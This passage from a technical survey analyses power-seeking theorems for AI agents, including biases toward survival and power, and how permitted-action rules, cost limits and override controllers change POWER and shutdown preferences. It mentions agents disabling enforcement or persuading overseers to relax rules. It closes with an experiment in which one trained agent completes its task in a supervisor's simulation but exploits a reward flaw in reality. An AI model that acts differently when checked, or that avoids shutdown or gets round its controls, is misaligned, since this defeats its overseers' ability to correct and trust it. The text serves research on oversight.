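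Gallow also proves a limit on how large this bias can get. In a choice among n actions, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best, which is 25 percent for three actions. In the extreme case, one of the three actions is spread over so many worlds that its expected utility is always close to the average. That action is best only when the other two are both below average, which happens a quarter of the time.

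Gallow finds two other biases in decisions with several stages. One is toward preserving the agent's present desires, which was on Bostrom's list. The other is toward actions that leave more choices for later, in line with Turner and colleagues. This second bias can be larger, but it can conflict with the preference for certainty. Suppose that stopping leads to one certain world, while continuing lets the agent choose between two lotteries, each spread evenly over four worlds. Gallow's assumptions imply a 60 percent probability that the agent continues. That probability would be 67 percent if the two later options were certain, and it falls toward 50 percent as they become more uncertain.

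Staying alive may well be such a case. Gallow suggests that if the agent is highly novel and disruptive, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it. Improving its own reasoning also leaves more to chance, because the agent can't foresee which choices it will make afterwards. He therefore denies that a bias toward later choices amounts to a bias toward survival, resources or power, although they may coincide in particular decisions. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligent machines would lead to catastrophe by default.

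This conclusion depends heavily on what the later options are. If one choice led with certainty to a thousand options and the other to only one, the probability would be above 99.9 percent. Gallow's results don't rule out such cases, but someone who wants to predict that a machine will avoid shutdown has to show that the machine faces such a case.

### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney wants a definition of power that doesn't depend on discounted rewards or on a particular kind of environment. He uses finite decision trees, in which some nodes are choices, others are chance events with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy is a rule, possibly randomized, for what to do at every choice node. Each strategy produces a lottery over the outcomes. An agent's position in the tree therefore determines which lotteries are available to it, and its power depends on how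 wide a range they cover.

A "random agent" in Tarsney's sense maximizes expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions: permuting the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and with probability 1 the agent prefers some outcomes to others. The distribution can otherwise be anything, so Tarsney, unlike Gallow, doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

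He then asks how well various rankings of positions by power predict which of two positions a random agent will choose, whatever distribution its utilities come from. A ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher with probability 1.

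One position has at least as much power as another if it offers all the same lotteries, and more if it also offers others. Proposition 1 states that having more power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. An agent never strictly prefers the smaller set, because the larger one contains all the same lotteries. Since agents can randomize, the smaller set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its lotteries. A flat boundary can therefore separate it from any lottery that only the larger set contains. This boundary corresponds to a utility function under which the extra lottery is better than everything in the smaller set. The same is true of slightly different utility functions, and together they have positive probability. The preference for the larger set isn't certain, because other agents gain nothing from the extra lotteries and are indifferent.

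**Interiority** is a stronger relation that requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. By Proposition 2, this is absolutely convergent. Any agent that doesn't value all outcomes equally can start with its favorite lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent prefers the resulting lottery, which is still in the larger set.

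Tarsney admits that real choices rarely or never satisfy either relation, since most actions give up something, but he thinks the relations approximate some important cases. A dead agent has only one lottery available. If it could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival offers at least as much power, because its lotteries include the dead agent's. He and Gallow differ over what counts as an outcome. If an agent can care whether it is dead or idle, the two lotteries differ and inclusion no longer applies.

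**Permuted inclusion.** To compare positions that lead to different outcomes, Tarsney counts one position as having at least as much power as another if some permutation of the outcomes turns every lottery available from the second into a lottery available from the first. He shows in Proposition 3 that power in this sense is weakly but not strictly convergent. The proof is that a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or its permuted copy, and that extra lotteries can't make a position worse.

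The statement about equal likelihood holds if the permutation is its own inverse, as in Turner and colleagues' theorems. Tarsney allows any permutation, and a check outside his paper shows that the proposition then fails. Let the agent choose between two lotteries over three outcomes, where the second lottery moves each probability in the first along by one place. Suppose that one outcome has utility close to 1 and the other two have utilities close to 0:

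| Outcome with utility near 1 | Value of first lottery | Value of second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/3 |

By Tarsney's definition, the two positions have equal power. But if each outcome is equally likely to be the favorite, the agent chooses the second lottery about two times in three. Allowing only permutations that are their own inverse fixes the proof. Tarsney's Proposition 4, his claim of strict convergence for a version of permuted inclusion with interiors, relies on the same step and needs the same fix.

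The negative half of Proposition 3 is unaffected. Suppose that one option gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A with B turns the first option into (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), so the second option contains a copy of the first plus an extra choice. But an agent that prefers A to B takes the first option and one that prefers B to A takes the second, so the extra choice doesn't make the second option more likely to be chosen.

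### Why no ranking covers every case

All of these relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that this can't be avoided, because no ranking of all positions is even weakly convergent. With six outcomes, as in the running example, the proof compares these two positions:

- In the first, the agent rules out one outcome of its choice, and the other five have probability 1/5 each.
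- In the second, the agent raises one outcome of its choice to probability 3/8, and the other five have probability 1/8 each.

An agent that is easy to please, with utility 1 for five outcomes and 0 for one, gets 1 in the first position and 7/8 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/5 in the first and 3/8 in the second. Distributions that satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions can make either type almost certain. So for any ranking of the two positions, some distribution makes most agents choose the lower-ranked one.

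A numerical measure such as POWER can rank every pair of positions, but only after someone picks a distribution over utilities. With independent uniform utilities, the best available lottery is worth 0.571 on average in the first position and 0.589 in the second. POWER would therefore rank the second position higher, which would be the wrong prediction for agents that are easy to please.

### Absolute power

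This problem doesn't arise when an agent has absolute power, meaning that it can bring about any outcome with certainty. Its set then contains every possible lottery, so by inclusion it has at least as much power as it could have anywhere else. No agent can prefer another position, whatever its utilities are. In the running example, a perfectly patient agent at the start has absolute power over its final state, and it loses some of that power whichever of the three first actions it takes.

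Real agents will never have absolute power, but a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly complete control than for one that has to choose between different kinds of partial control.

How much the agent would risk depends on what it already has. Suppose that absolute power would give it its best outcome, worth 1, and that a failed attempt to gain that power would leave it with an outcome worth 0. The attempt is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 50 percent when the agent's present prospects are worth 0.5, or above 95 percent when they are worth 0.95. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have nothing like absolute power, and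 where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. He thinks the convergence results may be of relatively little use in predicting what AI agents will do in such a world.

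## Rules that fix which actions are permitted

An agent can have far less than absolute power because someone else decides what it may do. In the simplest case, the agent must keep to a fixed list of permitted actions. A bank might let a clerk approve loans up to a certain size, or a company might let a program read its customer database but not delete anything. Thorstad and Tarsney each list the main power-seeking theorems, and neither includes one stated for agents under such rules. But the existing theorems already cover agents with a fixed list of permitted actions.

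### A permitted list leaves a smaller MDP

If a rule removes some actions from an MDP but leaves at least one in every state, the result is another MDP. The nearest published statement of this is in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014), which was motivated by medical software that would offer doctors several acceptable treatments instead of dictating one. The paper assigns each state a non-empty set of allowed actions, from which the user may choose freely. It then builds a second MDP with only the allowed actions and the opposite sign on every reward, and proves that the negative of this MDP's optimal value is the value under the worst permitted choices. If the rewards keep their original signs, the same construction gives the best value an agent can achieve under the rule. This last step follows directly from the definitions but is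 not part of the paper's theorem.

The theorems don't apply directly to rules that permit an action in one state and forbid it in another, because Turner and colleagues' model uses a single list of actions for all states. This is easily fixed by giving each forbidden action the same effect as some permitted action in that state. The forbidden action then only duplicates a permitted one, so the agent's set of visit distributions is exactly the set that permitted policies produce.

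Every theorem therefore applies, as long as its conditions refer only to permitted policies. Suppose a rule forbids the moves from the right hub to R2 and R3. The agent then has 6 permitted policies instead of 18, and 4 visit distributions from the start instead of 6. The start's permitted reachable set shrinks from 9 states to 7, and the right hub's shrinks from 4 to 2.

The non-dominated visit distributions also have to be worked out again. In the earlier example of two neighboring rooms, if a rule forbids waiting, the agent can only go back and forth, so that behavior is no longer dominated.

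### Less POWER, but sometimes in a different order

Let F(s) be the set of visit distributions available from state s under one rule, and F′(s) the set under a stricter rule. Everything in F′(s) is also in F(s), so for every reward function r,

max over F′(s) of f · r ≤ max over F(s) of f · r

Here f · r is the value of a policy with visit distribution f. The steps that turn this maximum into POWER cannot reverse the inequality, so tightening a rule never raises POWER at any state, whatever the reward distribution and discount rate. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses the same principle for limits on cost, where relaxing a limit never reduces the optimal value.

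A rule can lower POWER in one state and leave it unchanged in another. Suppose an agent can wait in either of two rooms, A and B, or move between them. With independent uniform rewards, both rooms have POWER 2/3. If a rule forbids the move from B to A, an agent in A loses only the option of going back and forth, which was never better than settling in the better room, so A keeps its 2/3. An agent in B can only stay there, so B falls to 1/2. The rooms had equal POWER without the rule because the agent could undo every move. The rule makes the move from A to B irreversible, and the resulting gap in POWER is the same at every discount rate.

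Permitting fewer final states lowers the average reward of the best one and raises that of the worst. In a hub with k permitted final states and uniform rewards, the best has an average reward of k/(k + 1) and the worst has 1/(k + 1). Cutting the final states from three to one therefore lowers the best case from 3/4 to 1/2 and raises the worst case from 1/4 to 1/2. The higher worst case matters to a rule-maker who doesn't trust the agent's choices, if the rewards represent what the rule-maker wants.

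Companies already combine rules by intersection, allowing an action only if every rule allows it. In an MDP, adding a rule this way cannot raise POWER in any state. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent may use a tool only if the rules on its role, the data, the budget and several other matters all allow it. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent may use only the tools that both are allowed to use.

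However, it can change which state has the most. The table shows how several rules affect the running example when rewards are independent and uniform. The last three columns give the probability that each first action is optimal for a perfectly patient agent.

| Forbidden move | Right hub POWER | Left hub POWER | *right* | *left* | *off* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
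| To R3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| To R2 and R3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| To L2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| *Off* at the start | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 | – |

When the rule forbids R2 and R3, the right hub's options no longer contain a copy of the left hub's, but the left hub's options contain a copy of the one that remains on the right. By Proposition 6.9, most reward functions then make *left* at least as likely to be optimal as *right* at every discount rate, which is the reverse of what the proposition implies for a free agent. Anyone who applies the theorems to an agent under a rule has to check the copy condition again, because relying on the map of the environment may give the wrong direction.

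A rule can also strengthen a tendency even though it never increases POWER. For example, forbidding L2 widens the gap between the hubs from 1/12 to 1/4 and makes *right* optimal more often. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) warn in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that, in practice, restrictions can push an agent onto paths that nobody anticipated.

Shutdown becomes a more common choice as the rule removes alternatives to it. If n other final states remain, a patient agent with independent rewards prefers to switch off with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 when one alternative is left and 1 when none is. An agent with γ = 0 doesn't look ahead to the hubs, so each first action is still optimal with probability 1/3 under any rule that applies only there.

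### Rewards on forbidden states

An orbit also includes reward functions that reward states the rule makes unreachable. Of the nine reward functions that give 1 to one state and 0 to the rest, three produce ties for a free and perfectly patient agent. If the rule forbids R2 and R3, the two functions that reward those states also produce ties, because the agent can't get the reward whatever it does. Five of the nine then produce ties, and *right* is the only optimal action under just one of the nine.

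The theorem remains true because "most" ignores ties, but it is less informative about the orbit as a whole. If an agent may reach only ten of an environment's 1,000 states, at least 990 of the 1,000 reward functions of this kind leave it indifferent. If all the rewards are different, a patient agent in the running example still has a strict preference, because the best permitted final state is unique.

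One could avoid the extra ties by deleting the forbidden states and permuting rewards only among the remaining ones. The result is a valid smaller MDP, and the theorems apply to it too. But this approach assumes that the agent's goals concern only states it is allowed to reach. A clerk may care a great deal about a promotion that the rulebook makes unreachable.

### Limits on expected cost

Some rules allow an action but limit how often the agent may take it, or how much of some resource it may use on average. A delivery robot, for example, might have to keep its expected energy use below some level. The standard model is the constrained MDP, in which the agent maximizes its expected reward subject to limits on one or more other expected quantities. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) describes which patterns of behavior the agent can achieve and reduces the problem to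 a linear program, in which the objective and the limits are all weighted sums.

The reduction works with a more detailed version of the visit distribution. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the probability that it starts in s. The agent then chooses the numbers ρ(s, a) to maximize

Σ R(s) · ρ(s, a)

subject to these conditions:

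- No ρ(s, a) is negative.
- For each state s, the sum of ρ(s, a) over the actions equals β(s) + γ · Σ P(s | t, b) · ρ(t, b), where the second sum runs over every state t and action b.
- For each cost c, Σ c(s, a) · ρ(s, a) is no higher than the limit.

The condition on each state s requires the total visits to s to equal the starts in s plus the arrivals from a previous state. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability with which the agent should take action a there. Without the limits on cost, there is always an optimal policy that never randomizes, but under those limits the agent may do better by randomizing.

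Suppose R3 has reward 1, L1 has reward 0.8 and every other state has reward 0. A rule limits the agent's probability of ending up in R3, measured from the start, to 1/2. At γ = 0.9, the best permitted policy without randomness goes to L1 and is worth 8.1 × 0.8 = 6.48. An agent that goes left or right with equal probability, and then to L1 or R3, gets 8.1 × 0.9 = 7.29 on average. Its policy uses only one more action than a policy without randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if a problem with M limits has any permitted policy, it has an optimal one that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness.

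The same example shows why the start state matters. Under the best policy, an agent that reaches the right hub goes on to R3 with probability 1, which would break the limit of 1/2 if the limit applied from the hub. Tercan and Ozay note that a constrained MDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, may have no policy that is optimal from every start state.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) found this problem in a case with long-run averages, and Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through the numbers. The agent may spend at most 12.5 percent of its time in bad states, on average. It is equally likely to go to a region with no rewards, where it spends 20 percent of its time in bad states, or to a fork. One branch of the fork pays $10 per step and the other pays $20 but puts the agent in bad states 10 percent of the time. An agent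 that begins at the fork may take the $20 branch, but one that arrives there from the original start may not, because its average over both possibilities would be (20 + 10)/2 = 15 percent. Chong and colleagues describe part of the allowance as already "spent", which leaves only 5 percent at the fork.

The agent must give up the better branch because of bad states in a region it now knows it will never enter. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should apply only to things the agent can control. *On constrained Markov decision processes* points out that the problem disappears if the limit must hold on every run instead of on average. In the running example, a run that ends in R3 spends almost all its time there, so such a limit on time in R3 would forbid R3 altogether and amount to a permitted list.

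These problems arise because the agent can get stuck in different parts of the environment. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on long-run average cost never needs to randomize in more than K states, but it assumes that under any one policy there is at most one part of the environment where the agent could get stuck. The forks that Turner and colleagues study violate this assumption.

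### POWER under a cost limit

A state's POWER measures what an agent could achieve if it started there, so a limit that depends on the start makes POWER ambiguous. Take the simplest reading, in which the agent may move from the right hub to R3 with probability at most 1/2 whenever it is there. With uniform rewards, R3 is the best of the three final states one time in three. The agent then goes to R3 half the time and to the second-best state otherwise. The best of three rewards averages 3/4 and the second-best 1/2, so this case averages 5/8. In the remaining cases the limit has no effect and the average is 3/4. The right hub's POWER is

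2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 5/8 = 17/24

This is about 0.71, between the POWER of a hub without R3 (2/3) and that of a hub without the limit (3/4). More generally, if the agent may enter R3 with probability at most c, the hub's POWER is 2/3 + c/12.

If the rule instead counts from the start, an agent that always goes right has c = 1/2 at the hub and POWER 17/24. An agent that goes right only half the time has more of its allowance left when it reaches the hub, so it may enter R3 every time, and its POWER at the hub is 3/4. If the rule limits the number of visits, c also depends on the discount rate. For an agent that may make at most 4 discounted visits to R3 counted from the hub, c is 4/9 at γ = 0.9 and 4/99 at γ = 0.99. The hub's POWER therefore falls from 0.70 to 0.67 as the agent becomes more patient, although the rule has not changed.

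The proofs extend to cost limits only if the permutation preserves the costs. When the limit applies to R3 alone, exchanging L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 still gives every option on the left a counterpart on the right. Exchanging L2 with R3 would not, because the agent may go to L2 with certainty but not to R3. The permitted random policies form a set with finitely many corners, one of which is always optimal, so Turner and colleagues' lemma about finite menus applies to the corners. For most reward functions, *right* therefore remains at least as likely to be optimal as *left* for a perfectly patient agent. With independent uniform rewards, *right* is optimal with probability 0.44, compared with 0.50 without the limit and 0.40 if the rule forbids R3 completely.

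Applying the limit of 1/2 to all three states on the right leaves no suitable permutation. The agent can no longer make any of them certain, so its best plan is to divide its chances between the two best. The right hub's POWER falls to 5/8, below the left hub's 2/3, even though its permitted reachable set still has four states. Neither hub's options contain a copy of the other's, and a count for a perfectly patient agent shows that "most" reward functions favor neither side:

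- Among the nine functions that give 1 to one state and 0 to the rest, three favor *right* over *left* and two favor *left*.
- Among the 36 functions that give −1 to two states and 0 to the rest, three favor *left* over *right* and one favors *right*.

The limit hardly matters to an agent that seeks a single outcome, such as R1, because the agent still prefers an even chance of R1 to no chance. It matters more to an agent with two outcomes to avoid. If both are on the right, the agent can't guarantee that it will avoid both after going right.

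### Rules that depend on the past

A list of the actions permitted in each state doesn't take into account how the agent reached that state. Kaptein and colleagues explain why this may not be enough for an AI agent in a company. Reading a database and emailing someone outside the company can each be harmless, but sending the email after reading the database may leak confidential data. A list that permits both actions can't prevent the leak, and forbidding either one would also prevent harmless work.

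If permissions depend on what the agent did earlier, they are no longer a function of the state, and the MDP on the original states no longer describes the problem. The usual solution is to add a record of the relevant history to the state. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses this method for a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot must serve each person exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. The paper translates such a rule into an automaton, which has finitely many states and moves between them as events occur. Each state of the enlarged MDP combines a state of the world with a state of the automaton. Every policy in the enlarged MDP corresponds to a history-dependent policy in the original problem.

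Their result concerns rewards that depend on history, but the same construction works for permissions, though it can require many more states. If the record tracks whether each guest has received a drink and whether each has received a snack, there are four possibilities per guest. For ten guests, the record has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible values. Tripathi and colleagues' system also depends on history. Once an agent has spent a good part of its budget without producing anything, the system restricts it to actions that produce a draft or another usable result, so the state must include the amount spent so far.

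In the running example, the agent can reach each state in only one way, so a record of its path would add nothing. Suppose instead that a corridor leads from the left hub to the right hub, and the rule says that an agent that has been in the left hub may not enter R3. The right hub then has two versions. With uniform rewards, its POWER is 3/4 for an agent that came directly and 2/3 for one that came through the corridor. R1 and R2 each have two versions as well, and the theorems treat the versions of a state as separate states with separate rewards.

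Whether this makes sense depends on the agent's goals. Exchanging the reward of L1 with that of only one version of R1 can produce a goal under which R1 is worth having only if the agent has never been in the left hub. Some real goals depend on the route in this way, such as wanting money only if it can be earned honestly. But many goals don't depend on the route. To represent those, both versions of a state must have the same reward, and a permutation must move them together.

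The choice changes how likely each action is to be optimal. For a perfectly patient agent with independent rewards that ignore the record, *off* is optimal with probability 1/6, *right* with 3/6 and *left* with 4/6. These add up to more than 1 because the agent can reach R1 and R2 in either direction. If each version has its own reward, there are eight final states, and the probabilities are 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8. Shutdown becomes less likely to be optimal merely because the rule-maker needs to keep a record, much as the record of button presses changed the answer in an earlier example. Here, *left* is more likely to be optimal than *right* under both treatments, because exchanging L1 with R3 turns the three final states on the right into three of the four on the left and treats all versions of a state alike.

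### What the results assume about the rule

This argument assumes that the rule is fixed, complete, always enforced, known to the agent and unaffected by the agent's actions. Each assumption supports a different part of the argument.

If the rule changes over time, the smaller MDP is the right model only if the state includes the date or whatever else determines the change. For any two fixed lists, the stricter one still never gives more POWER. But the ranking of states by POWER can change while the agent is on its way. An agent that goes right because three final states are available there may find on arrival that the rule now permits only one, and that it would have done better on the left.

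A complete rule leaves every state with at least one permitted action. If a rule forbade all three moves out of the right hub, where the agent cannot wait, the model would not specify what happens next, and POWER there would be undefined. People often fill this gap by assuming that an agent that tries a forbidden move stays where it is. This adds an option, because the agent can now wait in the hub by repeatedly trying the forbidden move. If the rule forbids the move to R3, the agent can choose among R1, R2 and the hub, and with uniform rewards the right hub's POWER is still 3/4. If the hub also has a second, permitted action that leads to R3, the rule raises POWER to 4/5. Tightening a rule is guaranteed not to raise POWER only if it removes options without adding any.

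A state counts as reachable if the agent has any positive probability of entering it, so a rule that is sometimes not enforced leaves the state reachable. Tripathi and colleagues report that their system intervened in 94.8 percent of the events that violated its policies. Suppose a rule stops attempts to enter R3 at that rate and lets the agent try again. The agent would succeed after about 19 attempts on average. A perfectly patient agent would lose nothing by the delay, and its permitted reachable set and POWER would be the same as without the rule. At γ = 0.9, the rule still has a large effect because it lowers the average discount factor on arrival from 0.9 to 0.32.

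De Giacomo and colleagues enforce their rules through extra rewards instead of blocking actions, so an agent can break the rules when its own rewards outweigh the extra ones. The agent's options stay the same, but the symmetry between goals disappears because permuting the agent's own rewards doesn't move the extra ones. Suppose every final state except R3 gives an extra reward of 0.5 per step. With independent uniform rewards of its own, a patient agent chooses R3 with probability 1/384 instead of 1/6. If the extra reward were 1, the agent would almost never choose R3, although it could still reach it.

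An agent that doesn't know about a rule, or doesn't account for it, may still choose as a free agent would. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a common method, values each action by assuming that the agent can take the best action at every later step, so its solution is the policy that would be optimal without the rule. Algorithms that search for the policy with the highest total reward find the one that is optimal under the rule.

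Suppose the rule permits only R1 on the right and sends any agent that tries R2 or R3 to R1. With independent rewards, a patient agent goes right with probability 3/6 if it ignores the rule and 1/4 if it takes the rule into account. The right hub has POWER 1/2 in both cases, because POWER depends on what the agent could achieve and not on what it expects. The theorem about optimal actions would mispredict the agent that ignores the rule. But such an agent would have to know what R2 and R3 are worth, which an agent that learns only from experience could find out only while the rule was not in force.

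The remaining assumption is that the agent cannot change the rule. If the agent can disable the mechanism that enforces the list, or persuade someone to relax the list, it can still reach the forbidden states, but in more steps. The permitted reachable set then understates what the agent can reach, and an agent whose goal rewards R3 is no longer indifferent.

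## Outside controllers that can override the agent

A list of permitted actions rules out the others before the agent chooses, while other safeguards override the choice afterwards. For example, a driving instructor has a second brake pedal, and an operator can stop a robot in the middle of a movement.

### Modified-action MDPs

Langlois and Everitt describe this situation with a modified-action MDP. It is an ordinary MDP plus a function that gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent has policy π:

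P_A(a | π, s)

Without a controller, the function equals π(a | s), the probability that the agent picks a. The function depends on the agent's whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in another state before letting it act in the current one.

The simplest controller replaces the agent's action with a fixed action c with probability q, where q depends at most on the state and on the action the agent picked. This needs no new theory, because the override can become part of the transition probabilities:

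P̃(t | s, a) = (1 − q) · P(t | s, a) + q · P(t | s, c)

The result is an ordinary MDP. POWER and the theorems apply to it, as long as one checks their conditions against the new probabilities.

Langlois and Everitt note that this step does not work for every override, and one of their test problems shows why. An agent makes a single choice among three actions with rewards 1, 0 and −1. The controller favors actions that the agent's policy makes unlikely, selecting each with probability proportional to e^(−3p), where p is its probability under the policy. An agent that always picks the worst action gets an average reward of 0.46, the most that any fixed choice achieves. If the override were part of the transitions, a random policy could do no better, since its result would be an average of the results of fixed choices. But an agent that picks the three actions with probabilities 0.02, 0.33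 and 0.65 gets 0.55.

It follows from the definitions that the actions taken under any override still form a policy in the original MDP, though perhaps a random one. An override therefore never gives the agent more POWER than it would have if it could take all the actions itself, including the controller's.

### An override at the hubs

Suppose the running example has a tenth state, Hold, where the controller can keep the agent permanently. Hold's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, like those of the other states. Each hub has an extra action, available only to the controller, that leads to Hold. The controller takes it with probability q, whatever the agent picks. The results below are short derivations from the definition of POWER and do not come from a published paper.

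With probability 1 − q, an agent in a hub with k final states gets the best of them, which has an average reward of k/(k + 1). Otherwise it ends up in Hold, which has an average reward of 1/2 because the agent had no say in the matter. At every discount rate, the hub's POWER is therefore

(1 − q) · k/(k + 1) + q/2

If q is 0.2 at both hubs, the right hub has POWER 0.70 and the left hub 0.63. The right hub still ranks higher, but the gap has shrunk by a fifth, from 1/12 to 1/15. The right hub's reachable set has grown from four states to five because it now includes Hold, so counting reachable states would suggest that the controller had given the agent more options.

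Equal overrides also make shutdown more likely to be optimal. For a perfectly patient agent, *off* is optimal with probability 1/6 + q/3. At q = 0.2 this is 0.23, compared with 0.17 without the controller.

Now suppose the controller can intervene only at the right hub. The right hub's POWER is 3/4 − q/4, so the left hub has more POWER when q exceeds 1/3. The last column of the table gives the probability that the right side is better than the left for a perfectly patient agent.

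| Chance of override at the right hub | Right hub POWER | Left hub POWER | Right side is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The left side becomes the more likely choice at about q = 0.25, before the left hub has more POWER. At q = 0.3, an observer who expected the agent to go where it has more POWER would be wrong more than half the time.

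### Copies that no longer match

When q is the same at both hubs, swapping the left hub with the right hub, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2 still turns every option on the left into one on the right. Hold stays in place and has the same probability in both. For most reward functions, *right* therefore remains at least as likely to be optimal as *left*.

If q is 0.2 on the right and 0.1 on the left, the copy fails, as it did earlier when the moves out of the right hub were unreliable. For a perfectly patient agent, each option on the right gives 0.8 to a final state and 0.2 to Hold, while each option on the left gives 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem would not apply even if the two values of q were 0.2 and 0.2001.

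The theorem's conclusion could still be true without its condition, but a count shows that it can also fail. Suppose again that the controller intervenes only at the right hub, with any probability between 0 and 1:

- Ten reward functions give 1 to one state and 0 to the rest. The right hub has more POWER under four of them and the left hub under two.
- Ten reward functions give −1 to one state and 0 to the rest. The left hub has more POWER under one of them and the right hub under none.

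The one exception in the second orbit is the function that penalizes Hold. An agent in the left hub can avoid any single bad state, but an agent in the right hub cannot be sure of avoiding Hold. "Most" reward functions therefore favor neither hub, although the right hub has more POWER under independent uniform rewards when q is below 1/3.

The comparison with shutdown has the same problem even when both hubs have the same q. The result of switching off is certain, while every option beyond a hub carries some risk of Hold, so the right side has no copy of *off*. One orbit contains the 720 reward functions that assign −100, −10 and −1 to three states and 0 to the other seven. For a perfectly patient agent with q = 0.2, *off* is optimal and *right* is not under 198 of these functions, while *right* is optimal and *off* is not under 192. The difference comes from the six functions that put all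 three penalties on R1, R2 and R3. In the remaining cases, exchanging the rewards of Off and Hold pairs each function that favors *off* with one that favors *right*.

The same thing happens with a smaller q if the penalties are further apart. So even a slight chance of override at the hubs removes the guarantee that, for most reward functions, a perfectly patient agent is at least as likely to go right as to switch off. But under independent uniform rewards, such an agent still prefers to stay on 77 percent of the time at q = 0.2.

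### Which action gets the credit

All of this assumes that the agent takes the override into account. Because of how Q-learning keeps its records, an agent trained with it may behave as if no rule existed.

Q-learning and a related algorithm, Sarsa, keep an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step, they adjust one estimate toward the reward from that step plus γ times an estimate for the next state. When a controller can intervene, a programmer has to decide whether to credit the result to the action the agent picked or the one that happened. The programmer also has to decide which action's estimate to use as the value of the next state.

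Langlois and Everitt always credit the action that happened. Their algorithms differ in how they value the next state:

- **Q-learning** uses the highest estimate of any action there.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the estimate for an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the estimate for the action that happens next, which may be the controller's.

Suppose R1 has reward 1, L1 has reward 0.8 and all other states have reward 0, including Hold. The controller intervenes half of the time at the right hub and never at the left. At γ = 0.9, going left is worth 6.48. Going right would be worth 8.1 without the controller but is actually worth 4.05. Once learning has settled down, the algorithms would reach these values:

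| Algorithm | Action credited | Value learned for *right* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one that happened | 8.10 | *right* |
| Virtual Sarsa | The one that happened | 8.10 | *right* |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that happened | 4.05 | *left* |
| Q-learning | The one the agent picked | 4.05 | *left* |

In the first row, the algorithm treats each trip to Hold as a result of the controller's action, so its estimate for moving to R1 is unaffected. The highest estimate at the hub is then the same as for an agent that nobody interrupts. In the last row, trips to Hold lower the estimate for trying to reach R1 because the algorithm records the agent's pick. Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the pick makes the override part of the transitions, so Q-learning accounts for it.

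They prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be optimal without a controller if every action happens in every state infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none. In their counterexample, the first action is worth 2 and the second is worth −2. The controller replaces the third action with the second only if the agent is certain to pick the third. The third action is worth at least 2.8 and looks best while the agent is less than certain to pick it, but its value drops to −0.8 once the agent always picks it.

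An earlier experiment by Leike and colleagues had suggested that off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignore overrides, while on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they follow, do not. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ignores overrides just as Q-learning does.

### What the trained agents did

Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms in an environment where an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but gets the other option 10 percent of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy, and if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. They also tested an evolution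 strategy, which tries out whole policies and looks for the one with the highest total reward. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
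| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

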